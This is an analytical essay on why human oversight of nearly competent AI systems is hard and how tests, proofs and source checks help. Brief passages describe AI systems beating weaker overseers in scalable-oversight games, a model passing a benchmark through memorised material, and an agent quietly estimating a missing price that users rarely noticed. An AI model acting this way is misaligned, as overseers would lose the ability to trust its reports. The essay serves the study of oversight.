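Managers have often done the job they oversee, but Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, worry most about trainees, who might become good at verifying an AI's treatment plan without ever learning to make one. Unlike experienced surgeons, trainees may have no plan of their own to compare with the AI's. Vaishya and Vaish propose that trainees reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Answering first didn't protect the physicians in the heart-sound experiment from a failing AI, but it does give trainees practice.

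Some evidence suggests that AI can help trainees build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. An AI that points out a growth the trainee has overlooked gives her immediate feedback, which she might not get from a busy supervisor. Whether she learns from the AI probably depends on whether she still has to search for growths herself.

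### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places the main duty of human oversight on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to intervene in the system's operation.

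None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Companies also have little official guidance on how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has come out, and it covers quality management.

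A provider can probably meet these duties even if the overseers are out of practice, because nothing in the quoted parts of Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to do the task herself. Clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button would meet much of what the article requires, even if no overseer could tell when to press the button. The World Economic Forum makes this criticism, arguing that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can tell whether they should.

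The criticism is weaker against the Act as a whole, because Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose competent overseers. If a bank's overseers are competent in 2027 but have lost the skill by 2030, the bank is arguably in breach. But the article doesn't specify how to test competence or how much practice is enough, so a bank could rely on an old training certificate.

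Making overseers aware of automation bias may be the easiest duty to meet and the least useful. A company can put a warning on the screen and have overseers complete a course. But an overseer can know about the bias and still be affected by it, just as the Autopilot drivers kept looking away despite the car's reminders to pay attention.

Testing people without the AI would be more informative. Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" assessments for surgeons and compare them to aviation, where US regulators tell pilots to keep up their manual flying skills. A hospital could give its doctors a set of old cases every year and see whether their results decline. This would detect lost skill, but it could miss a doctor who looks less carefully only when the AI is running. To detect that, the hospital would have to test her with the AI on, using cases it knows the AI gets wrong.

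## Whether oversight really is hardest at this point

Rare errors, convincing errors, weak incentives and lost practice can each lower an overseer's catch rate as a system improves. That doesn't yet show that oversight is hardest when the system is nearly competent, because "hardest" could mean several things.

If "hardest" means that the overseer catches the smallest share of errors, oversight probably isn't hardest at near-competence. Catch rates tend to fall as systems improve, unless developers happen to remove the errors that were hardest to spot, and they tend to keep falling after systems pass near-competence. An overseer who catches 40% of errors when 3% of outputs are wrong will probably catch a smaller share when 0.1% are wrong.

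"Hardest" could also mean that each caught error takes the most time. In Lijo's model, with the numbers used earlier, an overseer who checks for the best length of time spends about one hour per caught error when the system is wrong 30% of the time, five hours at 3% and nine hours at 1%. The time per caught error also rises steadily as the system improves, until she stops checking. This matters less than it seems to, since each catch saves almost ten hours.

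Near-competence is a worst point only if escaped errors first become more common as the system improves, and then rarer.

### When a better system lets more errors through

As a system improves, the share of outputs that are escaped errors rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. Here is a hypothetical case in which it rises and then falls:

| Error rate, q | Catch rate, s | Miss rate, 1 − s | Escaped errors, q(1 − s) |
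|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 10% | 90% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% | 1.0% |

Between the first two rows, the error rate falls by a factor of 3.3, but the miss rate rises by a factor of 4.5, so more errors get through. Between the last two, the error rate falls by a factor of three, and the miss rate is already near its maximum, so fewer errors get through.

Any such rise has to end, because the rate of escaped errors can't exceed q. In the example, 2% of outputs were initially wrong and got through, so once the system is wrong less than 2% of the time, fewer errors get through than at the start, even if nobody checks. The rise can last longer if the overseer was better at the start. If she caught 80% of errors, the error rate has to fall below a fifth of its original level before improvement is guaranteed, but if she caught only half, it just has to fall below half.

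The catch rates in the table fall steeply. In the experiment where people searched pictures for tools, cutting prevalence from 10% to 1% less than doubled the miss rate, so people missed far fewer targets overall. In Lijo's model, the number of errors that get past a well-informed checker stays level.

A signal detection model can produce a rise, though, even when the overseer knows the error rate and makes the best possible decisions. Suppose she judges each output by how it looks and can't easily tell wrong outputs from correct ones (d′ = 1). She considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, and someone fixes every error she flags.

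| Error rate, q | Correct outputs she flags | Catch rate, s | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 97% | 8 |
| 10% | 35% | 73% | 27 |
| 5% | 13% | 44% | 28 |
| 3% | 5% | 25% | 22 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 10 |

More than three times as many errors get past the overseer when the system's error rate is 5% as when it is 30%. But she lets so few through at 30% only because she flags almost everything, including 83% of the correct outputs, so the system saves her very little work. If each escaped error counts as ten false alarms, her total losses fall each time the system improves, from about 660 per thousand outputs at the top of the table to about 100 at the bottom.

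The rise nearly disappears when errors are easier to recognise. With d′ = 2, about 13, 15, 10 and 6 errors escape at 30%, 10%, 3% and 1%. So even a sensible overseer can let the most errors through at near-competence, but mainly when errors are both hard to recognise and serious enough that she would reject most of a worse system's work. The people who receive the finished outputs may reasonably object to the rise, since the errors affect them and they don't share in the time she saves.

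### More outputs, more errors

The limit on escaped errors applies only to their share of outputs. If people give a better system more work, the number of escaped errors can keep rising even while their share falls.

At the review agency in *Flow-by-Flow*, for example, applications triple and the error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by 50%, say from 20 out of 1,000 to 30 out of 3,000.

The example assumes that the agency can review three times as many applications without becoming less careful. Suppose instead that a firm has 5,000 minutes for review and its overseer takes an average of five minutes to find an error. With 1,000 outputs, she spends five minutes on each. If 6% are wrong, she catches 38 errors and misses 22. The system then improves until only 3% are wrong, and the firm uses it for 3,000 outputs. She now has 100 seconds for each one, so she catches about 26 errors and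 misses 64.

Almost three times as many errors now get through, but a manager who counts only the errors she finds would see the number fall from 38 to 26, an apparent improvement. *Flow-by-Flow* makes the general point that institutions learn only from the errors they detect. It also cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

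The volume of work to review can grow quickly when anyone can submit it. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. By contrast, the number of hospital patients who need a scan doesn't triple when an AI gets better at reading scans.

More errors don't always mean a worse result, either. If the agency's 3,000 applications include three times as many useful medicines, ten extra harmful approvals might be acceptable. *Flow-by-Flow* replies that people judge a system by its absolute number of failures when a single error can do severe or irreversible harm. That standard is right for some harms, but it would also count against anything that people do more of because it has become safer.

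### An experiment with recruiters

The best-known evidence that a better AI can lead to worse decisions comes from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematics. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew which candidates were good enough.

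Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was almost always right. He told them how accurate their AI was. The first 12 résumés were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted towards a bonus of up to $20. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, the results were:

| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | How often they followed the AI | Time per résumé |
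|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Nearly 100% | 84.8% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance. The effect on accuracy is unclear. The two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time if the AIs were equally helpful (p ≈ 0.5).

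Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones. On this scale, recruiters gained 0.29 points from the 75% AI and 0.08 from the 85% AI, and the p-value for the difference was between 0.05 and 0.06. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which is fair for the results on time spent but too strong for those on accuracy.

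The recruiters may also have erred more by overruling the AI than by paying too little attention. Those with the 85% accurate AI overruled it in about a quarter of cases and were usually wrong to do so. They were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Recruiters with the nearly perfect AI fell even further short of their AI's accuracy, although they still did better than any other group.

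Escaped errors tell a different story from overall accuracy. If both AIs were exactly as accurate on these résumés as Dell'Acqua told the recruiters, the averages imply the following, per thousand résumés:

- With the 75% AI, recruiters corrected about 236 of its 250 errors and overruled it wrongly about 232 times.
- With the 85% AI, they corrected about 78 of its 150 errors and overruled it wrongly about 184 times.

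Escaped errors would then have risen from about 14 to about 72, the pattern people worry about. But it is hard to believe that recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own could correct 94% of an AI's errors. Even equally accurate people who ignored the 75%-accurate AI would normally have agreed with it about 62% of the time, not 53%. The calculation shows that escaped errors can rise sharply while overall accuracy barely changes, but it is weak evidence that they did here.

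Dell'Acqua's paper also contains a model in which decisions are worst at an intermediate level of AI quality. A worker can either put in the effort to find the right answer with certainty or accept the AI's recommendation. If the AI is useless, she always does the work herself, and if it is perfect, she never needs to. Errors occur only in between, when the AI is good enough for her to rely on but still sometimes wrong.

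This version of the argument assumes she is perfect when she tries, but the recruiters were far from perfect. The less reliable a person's own work is, the less accuracy she loses if a good AI leads her to skip it.

### When overrating the system makes it worse to use

Qi and Wang's finding that a better AI can make a worker achieve less holds only if she overrates the AI by enough. In their model, she spends a fixed time setting up each project, then chooses how long to review the AI's work, aiming to complete as many successful projects as possible.

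Suppose set-up takes 95 minutes and the worker needs an average of five minutes to find and correct an error. The table compares a worker who knows the AI's error rate with one who believes it is the square of the true rate, and so thinks an AI that is wrong 10% of the time is wrong only 1% of the time.

| True error rate, q | Successes per 100 hours, accurate worker | Successes per 100 hours, overrating worker |
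|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52 | 52 |
| 50% | 54 | 53 |
| 22% | 56 | 49 |
| 10% | 58 | 57 |
| 5% | 60 | 60 |

When the AI is wrong 22% of the time, the worker who overrates it thinks it is wrong only 5% of the time and stops reviewing. She then completes fewer successful projects than she would without AI. As the AI improves further, the lack of review matters less, and she catches up.

The fall happens while the AI is still quite bad. In this example, it can't happen once the error rate is below 5%, because even a well-informed worker would then stop reviewing. If set-up took a full working day, the worker who overrates the AI would do worse with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time than with no AI. That error rate is closer to what people usually mean by near-competence.

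In the model, whether a better AI improves results also depends on which outcome one measures. The accurate worker always completes more projects successfully with a better AI. But the share of her projects that fail also rises, from 4.3% without AI to 5% when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, because she reviews each project less and takes on more of them. This might suit her employer but not the customers who receive the failed projects.

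Overrating harms a firm more if the firm pays for the AI each time a worker uses it. Qi and Wang show that whenever a better AI reduces the number of successful projects, it reduces the firm's profit even more sharply, because the worker also starts more projects that the firm must pay for.

### What happens across many experiments

On average, people seem to gain more from working with a strong AI than with a weak one, which suggests that a better AI doesn't generally lead to worse results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also measured the AI on its own, people gained much more when the AI was better than they were.

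Across 171 comparisons, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. An earlier review by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a similar shortfall. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), that review also found that people working with AI typically did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

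These reviews are evidence against a general rule, but they don't exclude a rise in escaped errors. They compare different tasks and people, and few of the underlying experiments gave the same people better and worse versions of one AI. They also measure average performance, and a hospital might diagnose more patients correctly with a better AI while missing more of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues add that results varied a great deal between experiments and that their AI agents may have made mistakes.

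Testing people and AI together, on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, gives more detailed evidence. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses each reviewed ten intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

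Errors therefore hurt performance more than correct predictions helped it. But if both effects stayed the same size at every error rate, the AI would improve average performance as long as it was badly wrong in less than about a third of cases. This overstates the AI's benefit, since it counts every other case as one of its best. Under the same assumption, performance would keep improving as the AI did. Performance could decline as the AI improved only if people became much easier to mislead as errors became rarer, which the study didn't test.

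The nurses also got some cases wrong when the AI misled them, though they handled the same cases easily on their own. The researchers found that nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was wrong, and they don't think laziness explains the mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar effect in an experiment with radiologists, whose accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions.

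People can be misled by unreliable systems too, so a low catch rate is not unique to nearly competent ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence and was wrong 62% of the time. When the model was wrong, people who saw its answer adopted it more often than not. One form of help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the model got right, but had no clear effect on those it got wrong.

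### When the system is better than its overseer

A rival view is that oversight becomes hardest later, once a system is better at the task than the person checking it. She may then read an error without recognising it, or reject correct work because she is mistaken.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gives an example of mistaken rejection. The researchers collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics with hard-to-guess answers, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, but several of its correct answers looked wrong at first. When the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions and confirmed that Astra was right in each case.

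*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations in other physics benchmarks too.

This is what one would expect when a system's error rate falls below its overseer's. Suppose the overseer solves each problem herself and is wrong 5% of the time, and her errors rarely coincide with the system's. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, it is wrong in about two-thirds of their disagreements, but if it is wrong 2% of the time, it is wrong in under a third. In the second case, she would make the finished work worse by always trusting her own answer.

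The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment would have done better to defer to one of their AIs, which was right 85% of the time, while they were right 72% of the time on their own. The experiment therefore supports the view that people should defer to a more accurate system at least as well as it supports the conclusion it is usually cited for, that people pay too little attention to good systems.

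The physics problems also show that being outperformed doesn't make oversight impossible. Once a disagreement showed the experts where to look, they could work out who was right. But known methods could solve these problems, and experts might not be able to settle a dispute about a new theory this way.

The results also somewhat support the idea that better systems make less obvious errors. Weaker models made some mistakes that an expert would have spotted at once, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a problem with four. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems with web access, made subtler ones. In one case, it took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of the question.

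*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tests the rival view by having weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games. With the same large gap in general ability, the overseer succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time when it had to find a hidden flaw in code. Success rates fell further as the overseen systems got stronger. The systems in these games were trying to beat their overseers, so the results are weaker evidence about unintentional mistakes.

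It is hard to tell the two views apart by watching a single system improve, because its errors become rarer at the same time as it pulls ahead of its overseer. They make different predictions when only one thing changes:

- **A more skilled overseer takes over.** If the problem is that errors are rare, she should miss many of them too. If the system has outgrown its overseer, she should catch many more.
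- **Someone points out the passage that contains the error.** An overseer who missed it because she wasn't looking should now recognise it. One who lacks the knowledge still won't.
- **Errors become more common but no easier to recognise.** This should raise the catch rate of an overseer who had stopped looking, but do little for one who can't tell right from wrong.

The mammogram study fits the first view, since the radiologists found many of the same cancers once they knew that cancers were common. The physicists' corrections fit both views, because the physicists had made mistakes that the AI avoided but could recognise those mistakes on a second look.

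The views also differ about what happens in the long run. On a fixed task, the rate of escaped errors can't exceed the system's error rate, q, so a system that becomes reliable enough is safe to use without review, even if its overseer understands none of its work. But people tend to give better systems harder tasks. If the tasks get harder just fast enough to keep the error rate at 5%, while the overseer's catch rate falls from 80% to 10%, escaped errors rise from 1% to 4.5% of outputs. They won't fall unless the system improves faster than the tasks get harder, or the overseer finds a better way to check its work.

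## Verification by tests, proofs and sources

Reading is a poor way to catch errors that are rare, that look right, or that overseers are losing the skill to recognise. Verification is a check whose result doesn't depend on how convincing the work looks. If an overseer adds up the lines of an invoice, she gets the same total whether the layout is neat or sloppy, and whether she last found an error yesterday or a year ago.

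A check covers only what someone has specified. For example, checking the total on an invoice won't reveal that the invoice is for the wrong goods. A person still has to look for results that pass the check but aren't what the customer wanted.

Suppose a system is wrong 3% of the time, and 80% of its errors break a rule that a program can check. An overseer who only reads the work catches 40% of errors, so 18 errors per thousand outputs get through. If the program checks the work first, 6 errors remain, and if she catches 40% of those too, between 3 and 4 get through. Even if she stops reading because the work has passed the check, 6 get through. But a program that found 30% of errors would do harm if it led her to stop reading, because 21 errors would get through instead of 18.

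If the system has already run these checks and fixed whatever failed, the overseer receives work with an error rate of 0.6%, and she will find nothing by running them again.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to split 8,051 into its prime factors, but only one multiplication (and a glance at a list of primes) to confirm that the answer is 83 × 97. Much useful work is partly like this. An agent may take hours to find the setting that makes a program crash, but a programmer can try that setting in a minute.

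Checking also takes less time per output when a test can be reused. If a programmer spends two hours writing a test that replaces five minutes of reading per output, they recover that time after 24 outputs. Faster checks lower the checking threshold, so it becomes worthwhile to check better systems.

Other claims take about as much work to check as to produce. If a report recommends a supplier as the cheapest, one phone call can confirm the price, but only a search of the whole market can confirm that nobody charges less. Checking for omissions also requires a full search. A measurement may have to be repeated to be checked, and the outcome of a ten-year forecast may be known too late to help.

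### What passing a software test shows

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test passes, the program gave the right result for that input, but the program may still fail on others.

Suppose an agent writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. The function passes tests on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. It gets three years wrong in every 400, so testing 100 years picked at random would miss the mistake about 47% of the time. A programmer who knows the calendar would test 2100 on purpose. But she usually can't test every possible input. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion of them, and at a billion tests per second she would need almost 600 years.

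Tests can also fail correct code. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard measure of AI coding ability, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the project's code, and it passes if its change passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

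In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that named the function differently failed immediately. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description had left out. One description included only one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

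The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were difficult for o3, and the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set. But flaws are likely to be concentrated among the problems that a good model fails. Suppose a test catches 90% of wrong outputs and also rejects 5% of correct ones. If the system is wrong 30% of the time, only about one in nine rejections is a mistake. If it is wrong 3% of the time, nearly two in three rejections are mistakes with the same test. An overseer who sees a nearly competent system fail a test therefore has to consider whether the test is wrong.

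Passing a test can also mislead when the model relies partly on memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from notes on a later release of the software. This helped it pass, so the result overstated how well it would do on new code.

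OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. In 9.4% of all the tasks, weak tests were the problem that engineers named most often. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the figure at 4.1%. Weak tests are more dangerous for an overseer than overly strict ones because they let errors through rather than waste her time.

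### Code that a maintainer would accept

Code can meet its task description exactly and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, meaning add it to the official code. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. A change that fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential scores zero.

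In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. When a warning ran over several lines, the model sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go to the file. The maintainer had made using the function for all warning text an essential criterion, so the model's change failed.

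FrontierCode also checks the tests that the model writes. The graders run them on the code from before the fix, where they should fail. A test that passes on both the broken and the repaired code is no evidence that the repair works. An overseer can run the same check with almost no effort, without reading the tests.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a new version of the company's benchmark that puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a description reports a bug in one part of the code and a sibling part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. When the new version came out in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. This score differs from the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because acceptable changes can lose points for style. The share that met all the essential criteria was therefore at least 45.5% and probably higher.

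Maintainers also make mistakes. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, and reviewers often found subtle unhandled cases in the accepted code. In one project, an AI agent found a security hole. Merging therefore shows that a change met the maintainer's standards but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to turn their judgment into criteria that a grader could apply. That effort is worthwhile for a benchmark because people use it many times. Few overseers could spend a working week specifying what they want from one change, so in everyday work much of it stays unspecified.

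### What a proof checker does

Mathematics comes closest to complete verification. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already checked. Unlike a test, which covers one input at a time, a proof covers every case in the statement, even if there are infinitely many. The result of the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

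The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work this can save. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about another year to repair it.

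In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. Other agents usually checked an intermediate statement before work on it began, and they caught several false ones. A false statement can waste time, but it can't get into the finished proof, because Lean's kernel accepts a statement only with a valid proof.

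Someone still has to run the checker and look at what the proof assumes. Lean lets authors mark steps as unproved or add their own axioms, and an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom. The Fermat proof has no unproved steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at it. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could check the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

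The kernel is itself software, and the September release of Lean (2026) fixed three flaws in its logic that people had found with the help of AI. Anthropic also had two independent checkers confirm the Fermat proof.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake would be discovered.

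Suppose someone tries to repair the statement by adding the condition that c is smaller than a. This rules out the counterexamples with zeros and makes the statement true, but it also makes it trivial, because cⁿ is then smaller than aⁿ, and adding bⁿ can't make the two sides equal. A proof of a few lines would pass the kernel, and the file could still be titled "Fermat's Last Theorem".

A proof checker tends to expose a statement that is too strong, because a false statement has no proof, but it doesn't expose one that is too weak, because weakening a statement only makes it easier to prove. The same problem arises in proofs about software. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, and not that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

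Anthropic could use a program to compare its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the one in Mathlib, a library of Lean mathematics that human experts check. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to compare. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

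Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean exposed many small errors in the published arguments and 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record. In the most substantial case, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to prove a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem by a different route (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Human readers had had the published argument for decades, so this case is good evidence of the checker's value.

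But according to Xena, anyone who wants to confirm the statement has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of which aren't in Mathlib. That is only about one line in 7,700 of the whole. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit none of the infinite families. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no wrong definition left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and have no proof. It is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups, since a longer list is easier to prove complete.

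Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the one a reader expects. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think it had.

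Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, add that a correct proof may not be useful. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came with a version in ordinary language that they consider mostly incomprehensible. The Lean version leaves little doubt that the result is right, so people can rely on work that nobody could have checked by reading. Anyone who wants to understand why the result is true still has much of the work to do.

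In another case, a company used AI to finish a formal proof that a team of mathematicians had been writing. The team found it easier to rewrite the AI's part from scratch than to clean it up. Like FrontierCode's maintainers, they needed code they could build on, which the kernel doesn't check for.

### Checking that a source exists

People may skip even an easy check, such as looking up a cited court decision. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a claim against an airline, and the resulting brief cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. A colleague signed the brief without looking them up. The airline's lawyers searched for the decisions and couldn't find them. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Courts in several countries have since dealt with similar filings.

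The time required doesn't explain why a lawyer would skip checking citations. If looking up a decision takes a minute, and an invented one that reaches the judge takes her 50 hours to deal with, she should look up every citation as long as the system invents more than one in 3,000. But she has to believe that the system can invent cases, and the lawyer in the Avianca case said he hadn't known ChatGPT could. A citation also looks like evidence that somebody has already consulted the source.

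He tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. That answer did not verify the case, because it came from the same system as the citation and could be just as convincing and just as wrong. A search in a legal database would have shown whether the case existed.

Looking up a citation can confirm only that the decision exists. The lawyer still has to read the decision to see whether it supports her argument, and check whether a higher court has overturned it. If the brief leaves out an important decision favoring the other side, that is even harder to catch, because no citation points to it. A law firm should have a program look up every citation before anyone reads the brief. Most of the remaining errors will then be citations to real decisions that don't support the brief's claims, and those take longer to find.

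### Work that has no test

Many tasks that people give AI agents cannot be checked against a test, a formal proof or a single source. People usually check the agent's record of its steps instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user.

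In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save over four visits by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. The task was also ambiguous, because the aquarium charges different prices on different days. The three people who noticed this wanted different solutions, such as using the average price or the weekend price. No test could have determined the correct answer until the user had decided what she wanted.

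The second study compared three ways of summarising a record. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong at one step, for example when the agent reads a price from the wrong page.

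For the third study, the researchers added a list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to the relevant step. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the averages that the researchers report:

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
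| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 15% faster with the new display, but they caught 54% of them with either display. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People who accepted a wrong answer felt surer of it with the new display. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only barely distinguishable from chance. Many people also redid the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit. Half the answers were wrong, a far higher error rate than a nearly competent system would have.

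The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks beside requirements that the agent reported meeting. The ticks looked like the result of verification, but the researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A tick that appeared only after a program had compared the price with the aquarium's website would have been stronger evidence.

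People also tended to check the parts that had a clear answer, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. In the aquarium task, someone could confirm that the agent had subtracted correctly without asking where it got the child's price. Errors aren't necessarily in the parts that are easy to check, and checking the arithmetic doesn't reveal that one of the numbers is an estimate that shouldn't have been used.

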